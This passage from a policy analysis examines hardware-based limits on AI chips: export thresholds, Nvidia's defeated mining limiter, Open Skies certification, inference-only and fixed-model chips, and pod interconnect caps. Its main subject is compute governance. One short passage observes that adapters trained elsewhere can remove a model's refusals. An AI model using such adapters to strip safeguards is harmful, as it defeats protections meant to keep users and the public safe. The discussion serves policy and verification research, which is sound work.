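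### Machine tools that lock when moved

Computer-controlled machine tools cut parts for car engines, missiles and uranium centrifuges. Export lists classify them mainly by their precision and how many axes they can move at once. A government that has licensed a sale to a car factory also wants the machine to stay there. Several manufacturers, including DMG Mori and Mazak, have fitted devices that detect when a machine has been moved and prevent it from running until the manufacturer resets it.

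This limit restricts where the machine works without reducing its performance. It also makes the owner report the move, because they have to call the manufacturer to get the machine running again. Proposals to make AI chips depend on an operating licence would give the manufacturer or a regulator similar power.

There is little public evidence on how well the locks work. Investigators have found many foreign machine tools in Russian arms factories despite sanctions, but some arrived before the sanctions and others may never have had a lock. Owners have much less reason to leave a lock intact if they don't need the manufacturer's service and spare parts.

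### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The best-documented attempt to block a single use of a mass-market chip was made by a company on its own initiative. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency. Miners earned money by repeating a fixed calculation, called a hash, as many times a second as they could, and graphics cards were good at it.

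On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060, due on sale a week later, would mine Ethereum at about half its normal rate (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The driver, the program through which a computer operates the card, would detect features of the mining calculation and slow the card down. Games would run at full speed. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, an early news report, the card could compute about 40 to 45 million hashes a second without the limit and 20 to 25 million with it. A card's mining income is proportional to its hash rate, so the limit roughly doubled the time a card took to pay for itself, ignoring electricity costs.

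Nvidia also introduced separate cards for miners, called CMP, which had no display outputs. Anyone can see that the sockets are missing, and a card without them is of little use to a gamer. This limit was more like the turret missing from *Hiei* than the software at Aegis Ashore. The limit on the gaming cards, by contrast, left the mining circuits in place.

Reviewers doubted the limiter from the start. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* pointed out that miners had to defeat only one driver, which would then work for every RTX 3060. Nvidia replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* added that miners with earlier cards could keep using older drivers that had no limit.

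People claimed almost at once to have bypassed the limit, but the first claim rested on a leaked picture and the word of a Vietnamese Facebook group. In mid-March, about three weeks after the card went on sale, users found that a test driver Nvidia itself had released to developers let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed in some configurations. Nvidia said the driver contained code meant for internal use and withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. The handshake presumably kept out altered drivers, but it would not have stopped this one, which was genuine.

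Nvidia tried again in May 2021 with a revised limiter, which it put into new RTX 3060s and extended to new units of several faster cards. Owners of the original RTX 3060 could keep using the leaked driver. In August, an independent mining program raised the limited cards to about 70 percent of their full mining rate, so a card took about 1.4 times as long to pay for itself as an unlimited one, rather than twice as long. In early May 2022, NiceHash, which runs a mining marketplace, released software that restored the full rate. The revised limiter had worked fully for about three months and partly for about nine more.

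A few months before the full bypass, criminals who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that the company remove the limiter, but it did not. They also leaked certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software. If a limit relies on the manufacturer's signature, someone who steals the signing keys can get around it.

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and the next month users reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer applied the limit. Nobody had inspected a mining farm at any point. Nvidia wanted to make its gaming cards less attractive to miners, and a partial limit that lasted a year may have been enough for that, but it would have failed in the first month as an assurance to a rival government.

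### The Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members, 34 of them by 2018, fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Each state wanted to see its neighbours' forces without revealing too much about its own, so negotiators limited the sensors' ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects still appear separate. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), as published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed resolution no finer than 30 centimetres for photographs and video, 50 centimetres for infrared and three metres for radar.

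For cameras, the negotiators turned this into a minimum flying height. Detail becomes coarser roughly in proportion to distance, so a camera that resolves 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres resolves about 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres, and its crew was not allowed to use it any lower. The camera could still capture finer detail than allowed if the aircraft descended, so a representative of the observed state was on board to make sure it did not. The sensors also had covers that the crew could remove only from outside the aircraft, which prevented photography on the way in and out.

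Members certified each type of aircraft together with its sensors, under annexes reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*. Visiting experts had up to three eight-hour periods to examine the aircraft on the ground. They could ask the owner to open panels and could keep their measurements and notes without showing them to the host. The treaty allowed only commercially available sensors, which probably made this openness easier to accept.

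The aircraft then flew over a calibration target, a series of black and white bars of different widths. Experts measured a camera's resolution by the width of the narrowest bar they could distinguish on the film, and used it to set the minimum height. An owner had a reason to make its camera look worse than it was, because a poorer result meant permission to fly lower. The visitors therefore had the right to check the target, watch the crew operate the sensors and monitor the development of the film. If the participants could not agree on a report, the aircraft could not make observation flights until they did.

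Certification covered a type of aircraft, so the observed state also needed to check that the plane on its runway matched the one its experts had tested. It had up to eight hours before a flight to do this, using X-ray and ultrasonic equipment if it wished, and to look for anything the treaty did not allow.

The change from film to digital cameras strained this arrangement. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* quotes Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, telling Congress that digital techniques gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure and bases. Brookings found the alarm surprising, since members had discussed the change for a decade and the United States was developing its own digital sensors. But Stewart's worry applies even if every image meets the 30-centimetre limit. The negotiators had limited only resolution,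 and at the same resolution a digital image can be more useful than a film one because it can be easier to enhance, copy and compare by computer.

In 2018 Russia presented a new aircraft, the Tu-214ON, with a digital camera. Inspectors joined four demonstration flights in May, according to Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018). In September, more than 70 experts from 23 states examined the aircraft. Sergei Ryzhkov, a Russian official, said the images had convinced 22 delegations that the camera met the limit at four heights, according to UAWire's *US disallows Russia to use new Tu-214 for Open Skies observation flights*. The head of the American delegation refused to sign. Defense News' *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights* (2018) reported Ryzhkov's complaint that the delegate gave no reasons and cited direct instructions from Washington.

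The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) described the refusal as an apparent snap decision, made while members of Congress were objecting to Russia's new sensors. A year earlier, however, the White House had opposed an attempt by the House of Representatives to bar the Pentagon from buying digital cameras for its own treaty flights. In a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, it argued that the ban would keep the United States from "keeping pace" with Russia's upgrades. The United States signed the certification for the Russian aircraft on 24 September 2018, about two weeks after the refusal, according to Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018).

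The delay had little effect on Russia because a quarrel over flight quotas involving Georgia had already stalled the treaty's flights that year, according to the research group BITS (2018). Disputes about Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, which the Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes, did the most damage to the treaty. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia a little over a year later. Neither seems to have publicly accused the other of getting around the certified resolution limits.

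### Settings, hardware and joint certification

The receiver, the 9 Hz camera and the limited graphics card all had hardware that could do more than its software allowed. Once someone found a way around such a limit, other owners could often copy the method with little effort. Missing display sockets and a sensing chip that destroys itself are physical limits, and getting around one generally takes work on each device.

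Limits that depend on settings can also last. The Open Skies height limit was a setting that a pilot could have broken in minutes. It appears to have held because the state it protected had measured the camera, examined the aircraft before the flight and put its own people on board. Joint certification gave that state a measured figure to enforce, and the later inspection tied the figure to a particular machine. Certification also gave each participant a veto, which the United States used for two weeks without explaining why.

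In a similar procedure for AI chips, experts from both sides might measure a sample and then check that the installed chips match it. There were only two Tu-214ON aircraft, but a large AI developer may have hundreds of thousands of chips. The aircraft also flew to the state that feared them and stayed for days, whereas an AI data centre stays on its owner's territory and runs all year, so inspectors would have to visit it repeatedly.

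### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

Nvidia's customers wanted to make money from cards that cost a few hundred dollars. A state might spend far more on unlocking AI chips, and it would have strong reasons to keep any success secret. Nvidia learned of the bypasses because people published them, and it could revise the limiter in response. A government that relied on a similar limit in a rival's data centre might not find out that the limit had failed.

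Ethereum mining was also an easier target than AI training. The currency's public rules fixed the calculation, so Nvidia knew exactly what its driver had to detect. AI developers change their training methods all the time, and training shares much of its arithmetic with inference, which a limit would have to allow. However, Nvidia was protecting the supply of a consumer product and had little reason to pay for the strongest security it could build. The failure of Nvidia's limit is good evidence against limits that depend on a driver recognising a forbidden program, but weaker evidence against a dedicated security circuit.

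The largest difference is that AI developers combine chips. Export rules can limit each thermal camera separately because a hundred slow cameras cannot do the work of a fast one. A miner whose cards ran at half speed could make up for it by buying twice as many, losing only the price of the extra cards, since each card worked alone. An AI developer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them, which weakens any export threshold that applies to each chip separately. But training requires fast connections between the chips, and those can be limited too.

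## Chips with reduced performance and chips made only to run models

The first American export rule for AI chips, issued in October 2022, required a licence to sell a chip to China only if it scored at least 4,800 on a scale of computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by lowering either figure, and it chose to slow the links between chips. A year later the United States dropped the link threshold and tightened the limits on speed, so Nvidia redesigned its chips again. The resulting chips are the best evidence so far of what a throughput cap, an upper limit on how much computation a chip can do per second, achieves once a determined buyer has the chips.

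### How the rules measure a chip

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) measures how fast they can do this with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations in their data sheets. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without the bit length in the formula, its score would depend on which speed the manufacturer quoted. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

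Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia built for China, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for the H100, but the chip reaches it only when it can skip zeros in the data, and the rule doesn't count it.

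The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Both chips have a processor of about 814 square millimetres, so the H100's density is 19.4 and the H20's is 2.9. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this measure to stop buyers from replacing each restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a chip were cut into quarters, each quarter would have a quarter of the TPP but the same density. To get under a density limit, a manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same performance, which makes every unit of computation more expensive.

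A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For a tier of weaker chips, the 2023 rule let exporters notify the government instead and wait 25 days for a possible objection. The minimum for that tier was a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 falls just outside both conditions, since its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2. An American official called the new limits a "bright line restriction", according to Export Compliance Daily. Such limits are easy to enforce, but manufacturers can also use them to work out exactly how fast their next product can be.

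Chips that a manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. The exemption depends partly on what the manufacturer intended, which is as hard to check for a graphics card as for a navigation receiver.

### The chips Nvidia made to fit

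Nvidia's published specifications show how each redesign followed the rule in force at the time.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for China | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

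The A800 and H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced, and only their links to other chips were slower. The Bureau of Industry and Security learned that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The law firm Hughes Hubbard explains that the 2023 rule removed the threshold for link speed, which brought both chips under export controls. By then the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that argues for tighter chip controls.

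For the H20, Nvidia then restored the fast links, used faster memory than the H100's, and cut arithmetic performance by 85 percent. The chip complied with the 2023 rule, which set no limit on memory or links.

It is hard to tell from outside how permanent these reductions are. In 2022 Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, but it did not explain why. The H20 reportedly has about 59 percent as many active processing units as the H100, yet it does only 15 percent as much AI arithmetic, so Nvidia must also have slowed the units that still work. A data sheet does not show whether it did so with permanent changes to the circuits or with firmware, which someone might be able to replace. Buyers do not seem to have tested whether the reductions can be reversed, at least in public, and it was easier for them to buy more chips.

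In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that buyers would build supercomputers with it. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

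### The H200 rule of January 2026

The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre company Introl, gives the chip's TPP as 15,832, more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence. The commentary *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls it six times as powerful as the H20. This roughly matches the difference in arithmetic speed, which is 6.7 times, but the H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast.

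The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026 and kept the licence requirement. Officials had presumed they would refuse applications for China and Macau, but they now decide case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, one of the chips the rule gives as an example, has a TPP of 20,800 by Introl's figures, 1 percent below the limit. Officials appear to have set these thresholds to fit chips already on sale, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia designed new chips to stay within the limits.

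Two of the conditions matter for verification. An independent laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment and confirm that its TPP, memory and link speeds are no higher than the exporter stated. The 2023 rule used the highest speed listed in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure. The laboratory chooses the sample and cannot have a financial stake in the sale. The testing resembles the certification of aircraft under the Open Skies Treaty, except that only one side takes part, because the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. The test assures the American government that the exporter has described its product honestly. It gives less assurance about the future, because the laboratory cannot measure how fast a chip might run after the buyer modifies it.

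The rule also limits the total computing power an exporter can send to China, which the earlier thresholds did not. For each chip model, the total TPP an exporter sends to China may be no more than half the total it has shipped to American customers. The limit therefore rises with every chip of that model sold in the United States.

The remaining conditions are mostly promises, and the chip itself enforces none of them. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer will screen its customers, and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

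### What buyers did with slower links

In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text using 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours in total, and the main phase lasted less than two months. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and failed experiments. V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time.

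The H800's slower links affected how DeepSeek designed and trained its V3 model. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of the weights are in separate groups called experts, which are spread across many chips, so the chips must constantly send data to one another. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

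Those 20 units are about 15 percent of the chip, but the export cap accounts for only part of that loss. The cap slowed only the links inside each server. Data travelling between servers used ordinary network equipment at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip, and would have done so with H100s too, so DeepSeek would have needed some of this engineering anyway. Good engineers can work around a cap that leaves 400 gigabytes a second, so a limit meant to prevent training would have to be far tighter.

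DeepSeek's success does not show that export controls had no effect. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was complaining about bans, which limit how many chips a company can get, rather than the H800 cap, which made each chip slightly less useful.

### Why the H20 is good at running models

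According to IFP, the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, although it can do only 15 percent as much arithmetic per second. This is possible because a chip must fetch data from memory before it can calculate, and the slower step limits its speed.

A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chip reads all the weights involved for each token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so serving a single user takes one operation per byte read. If the chip serves 30 users at once, it can read each weight once and use it 30 times, which makes 30 operations per byte.

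An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory (989.5 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second), and an H20 can perform about 37. With fewer than about 37 users at a time, both chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. The H20's memory is 1.19 times as fast as the H100's (4.0 divided by 3.35), which almost exactly accounts for the 20 percent.

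By the same calculation, the H20 loses its advantage when an operator serves hundreds of users at once, because this takes far more arithmetic per byte and the H100 is then faster. The H100 is also much faster at reading a long prompt, because a chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. Training also uses large batches, so its speed depends mainly on arithmetic as long as the links between chips are fast enough. The H20 is therefore an existing chip that is weak at training and strong at inference, and Nvidia achieved this with an ordinary design by reducing arithmetic relative to memory.

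### Why a limit on each chip does not limit a cluster

Chips that are weak at training can still be used for it in large numbers. About 67,000 H20s can match the arithmetic throughput of 10,000 H100s. IFP describes Chinese orders in early 2025 for 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. At that price the H20s would cost about $820 million, compared with about $300 million for the H100s at a typical price of $30,000. They would also draw nearly four times as much electricity. The full penalty would be larger, because more chips need more network equipment and spend more time waiting for data from one another. Even then, the performance cap would only raise the cost of training by a few hundred percent, which might deter a start-up but not a state prepared to spend billions.

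The 1.3 million H20s in the Chinese order would have roughly matched the arithmetic performance of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster in the world, which consisted mainly of H100s and H200s. IFP calls the order more than six times the size of Colossus, but that compares numbers of chips and so overstates the H20s' arithmetic performance. IFP's comparison is closer to the truth for inference to small numbers of users at a time, where memory matters more.

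Ansari observes that export controls rely on regulators being able to keep restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but don't give regulators a way to do this. The United States does have one rule about clusters, which requires exporters to get a licence for many less powerful chips too, including the H20, if they know the chips will go into a Chinese "supercomputer". The rule defines this as a system capable of 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within about 1,200 cubic metres.

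IFP estimates that about 2,700 H20s would reach that level, so the buyers would have had to divide their order among some 500 separate data centres to comply. IFP also thinks Tencent, one of the buyers, had probably already broken the rule by training a large model on H20s. The evidence is indirect because Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took. IFP calculated only that a cluster below the limit would have needed at least four months.

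Nothing in the chip prevents an owner from crossing the supercomputer threshold. One company commenting on the 2022 rule pointed out that a Chinese operator could build a system below the limit and quietly enlarge it later. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a fairly weak form of monitoring. It said it would add more organisations to its blacklist and that it expected exporters to evaluate the information they come across in the normal course of business.

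In the same 2023 document, the bureau invited industry to propose technical ways to stop chips from working together in large enough numbers to train large models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested that it might exempt such chips from control. Its example was a fixed set of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate with the outside at no more than one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. The chips might authenticate one another using cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamperproof hardware. Such a set could still train small and medium-sized models.

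The bureau wanted proposals that would be hard to circumvent, and asked how long the chips would take to reach the market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them. Demand may have been the most important question, because a manufacturer has little reason to develop a restricted chip unless the restriction lets it sell in a market that would otherwise be closed. The January 2026 rule opened the Chinese market to much faster chips without requiring any such restriction, so manufacturers now have less reason to develop restricted chips.

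### Chips designed for inference

Some companies make chips specifically for running models. Training requires more from a chip than inference because the chip has to store intermediate results to calculate gradients, represent very small changes to the weights, and exchange gradients with other chips. Designers can make inference cheaper by leaving out the additional memory, precision or links that training requires.

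The first chip from Groq, an American company, holds only 230 megabytes of memory and has no separate memory chips, so running a large model takes hundreds of them. This design generates answers quickly but is poorly suited to training. Yet Groq's published speed of 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives the chip a TPP of 6,000, well above the licence threshold. The H20 is far more practical for training but has less than half that TPP. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, which is a poor guide to whether the chip is practical for training.

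Amazon sells Inferentia chips for inference and Trainium chips for training, but an inspector would learn very little from the product names. Inferentia2 and the first Trainium use the same type of processing core and have the same amount of memory. The main hardware difference is that Trainium has more capacity for links to other chips.

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that can run only transformers, the type of model behind nearly all chatbots. This excludes older kinds of image model, for instance, but not the models that governments worry about. Training a transformer uses largely the same matrix multiplication as running one. Whether Sohu could train transformers depends on the rest of its design, and Etched has published little about that.

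These companies wanted to save money and electricity, and had no reason to make training impossible. A chip that is merely inefficient at training may still be useful to someone with many of them and good programmers, so a treaty could not simply declare today's inference chips safe. Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development would have to start early, and warn that most of the mechanisms they discuss need years of research first.

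### Chips with a model built in

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has taken specialisation much further. In February 2026 it presented a chip with the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. The chip runs faster because it does not have to fetch the weights from separate memory. Taalas reported that it could produce about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, many times faster than ordinary chips.

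The owner of such a chip cannot retrain the built-in weights, load a different model or restore the original weights of a model that a developer has weakened. To change the model, the owner needs a new chip from an advanced factory. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months by changing only a few of the chip's layers, but the owner would still depend on one of the few factories in the world that can do the work. This design is the closest in this section to the battleship *Hiei* without its turret and armour. It may be harder to reverse than the changes to the *Hiei*, because Japan owned the shipyard, whereas the chip's owner would need someone else's factory.

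The model on the Taalas chip can still be modified with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and load it onto the chip. Such an adapter can remove a model's refusals, so a fixed model that is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests might not stay safe. A chip that did not accept adapters would give stronger assurance but would be less useful to customers.

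The model's age is a bigger commercial problem. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas presented the chip. The model is also small, with 8 billion weights compared with V3's 671 billion. Buyers may accept an outdated model for simple, high-volume tasks, but a country that could use only such chips would fall further behind with every new model. And if someone discovered a dangerous ability in the built-in model, its developer could not correct the weights.

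An inspector could check a fixed chip by giving it many prompts and comparing its answers with those of the published model. Matching answers would be good evidence that the chip contained that model, but they would not rule out additional circuits, so the inspector would also have to examine a few chips physically or observe their manufacture.

### The blurred line between training and inference

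The main objection to all these designs is that a ban on training may not cover what governments want to prevent. The objection is based on changes in how developers build and use models, and it applies even to a chip that cannot train them.

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts at problems. Each attempt can run to thousands of tokens, and generating the attempts often takes more computation than adjusting the weights. A developer could therefore do most of the work on inference chips and use fewer training chips to adjust the weights. IFP adds that developers use inference to produce synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another. It concludes that chips like the H20 had become critical to developing leading models, while export rules still treated inference as secondary.

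A developer can also make a finished model more capable without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, and the user can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 300 attempts it is about 95 percent. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that extra computation during inference might let a developer reach an ability with 10²⁴ training operations instead of 10²⁶. He offers this hundredfold reduction as an illustration and did not measure it. He also notes that the European, American and British training thresholds impose no obligations on inference.

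Many of the uses that governments fear only require running a trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2023 rule partly by the danger of automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and AI-assisted battlefield decisions. An army that already has the model weights could do all three on chips that can only run models.

One reply is that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both start from an existing model, which usually takes a large training run to create. A country whose chips could not handle such a run would depend on models from elsewhere. This argument is good if the best available models are closed, but much weaker if anyone can download a strong open-weight model and improve it.

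A developer pays for training once, but inference also has a recurring cost. A user who relies on 300 attempts to solve one problem has to pay for them again with the next. A limited supply of chips therefore restricts how widely anyone can use an ability that depends on heavy inference. This is reassuring about uses that require scale, such as running millions of AI agents, but less so about biological weapons, where a single success could be enough.

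Regulators can also limit inference directly. In 2025 IFP proposed controlling chips by memory speed, or restricting any data-centre chip with the most advanced kind of memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security included memory speed in its 2026 rule, but set the limit at 6,500 gigabytes a second, well above the H20's 4,000. A tighter limit would slow both reinforcement learning and ordinary chatbots, because a chip does the same computation whether it is generating an answer for a customer or an attempt that a developer will later use for training.

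This suggests monitoring how people use the chips instead. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But he judged none of them adequate against a state that runs the models itself, the case that matters most for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart focus on large training runs but accept that future agreements may also have to cover inference.

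The most promising reply is that a slow connection would delay reinforcement learning. After adjusting the weights, the developer has to send them to the chips that produce the next attempts. One copy of a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 is about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Sending it takes about 11 minutes at one gigabyte a second, the limit in the American government's 2023 example, and almost eight days at one megabyte a second.

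## Limiting the connections between chips

An interconnect limit lets every chip work at full speed but restricts how much data can pass between groups of chips. The owner divides a cluster into pods, each a small group of chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Each pod can run a model for customers at close to normal speed. If a developer tried to train one large model across many pods, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

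### Why a pod can run a model but not train a large one

To run a model, a developer needs enough chips to hold its weights in memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total, but twelve have enough. Scher and Thiergart expect larger groups of connected chips, or pods, perhaps of around 128 chips, to be more efficient at inference. Each pod can process its own customers' requests without data from any other pod.

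One pod can also train a model, but only slowly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, a plausible rate for training, 128 H100s would need about 24 years. Meta finished within months, mostly by running 128 groups of that size in parallel and pooling their gradients after every step. An interconnect limit makes that exchange so slow that adding more pods hardly speeds up training.

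The limit does not prevent training that fits inside one pod. In under eight months, the same 128 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that a 2025 draft treaty would allow for training a new model. Newer chips would need less time. By Rahman's figures, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips from the next generation does about 28 percent more arithmetic per second than 128 H100s. An agreement that defined pods only by number of chips would soon need revising.

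### The fixed set

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a "fixed set" of chips, chosen by the manufacturer, that could exchange data quickly only with one another. The proposal resembles the American government's 256-chip example from 2023. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets among the tools for a worldwide halt to large training runs, but concede that mechanisms requiring new hardware may not be ready to use.

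*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description, drawing on a workshop with hardware security specialists. The manufacturer would authorise each chip to connect only with the others in its pod. A root of trust, a protected component that a device's other security checks depend on, would help confirm that nobody had changed the firmware or added a chip. If a chip detected such a change, it would stop working.

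Broken parts are one difficulty. Meta had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1 405B, according to Rahman. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days. Many of these failures might not require a new chip, but a pod that could never accept one would gradually shrink. The pod would need a way to accept replacements while keeping out unauthorised additions, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

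It is also unclear which component should enforce the limit. The software that manages a cluster has information about the whole layout, but it may be easy to tamper with. A chip or network switch may be easier to secure, but it has information only about the devices directly connected to it. One possible solution is to encrypt all data that leaves a chip, so that only chips with the right keys can use it. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, but its fast links to other chips would probably need their own circuits. Encrypting those links would also benefit AI companies by helping to protect their model weights from theft.

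O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices could connect pods that are supposed to be separate. With many other on-chip mechanisms, an attacker has to defeat the protection on every chip. If a handful is enough to connect whole pods, an attacker might defeat the mechanism for a cluster with little effort, even if it is hard to break on any one chip.

### Adding the limit to existing data centres

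A fixed set helps only with future chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed changing the network around chips already in use. Special equipment would connect each pod to the rest of the data centre and have a physical switch with two settings. One would allow a normal high-speed link of about 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, and the other a link of about one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second.

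Cameras and random inspections would confirm the position of the switch, and the inspectors would not need to see the model's weights, its code or the customers' data. Scher and Thiergart rated the approach as highly feasible and thought it could be ready in less than two years, mostly by modifying existing products.

The equipment has to be the pod's only way to exchange data with the outside. To ensure this, Scher and Thiergart would monitor the supply of approved cables, in case someone substitutes faster ones, and might enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They note that a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for some training across pods, so confirming that there is no other connection is much harder than inspecting the approved cable.

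The same equipment could enforce different rules for different pods. For instance, a pod that generates long answers sends out few tokens per second, so inspectors could set a very low limit on its outgoing data. An agreement could also restrict the use of very large models by allowing only pods of about four chips. Such a model would not fit in one pod and would run very slowly if split across several.

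Some developers already limit outgoing data to make model weights harder to steal. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, so copying them over a slow connection takes a long time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures. These limits usually apply to a whole data centre and don't restrict the connections inside it. They also have to be stricter in one respect than limits meant to prevent training, because a thief needs to complete the transfer only once. A developer training a model must repeat a transfer thousands of times, so one that takes ten hours may be slow enough to discourage them.

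### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart used Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B to illustrate how tight a limit might be. They assumed pods of 128 H100s, the group size Meta used for most of its training run.

In ordinary training, each pod sends one gradient for every weight after each step and receives the same number back. At two bytes per gradient, this comes to about 810 gigabytes in each direction. Each step took about 6.2 seconds, so the required rate is:

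810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

For inference, they based the estimate on reading prompts, which moves more tokens per second than writing answers. Meta's system read about 5,000 tokens a second on 16 chips, which scales up to 40,000 on 128. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them (2¹⁷ = 131,072). The required rate is:

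40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 kilobytes

As a check, they also calculated that a pod took in 45 kilobytes of tokens a second during Meta's training run. Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as tokens.

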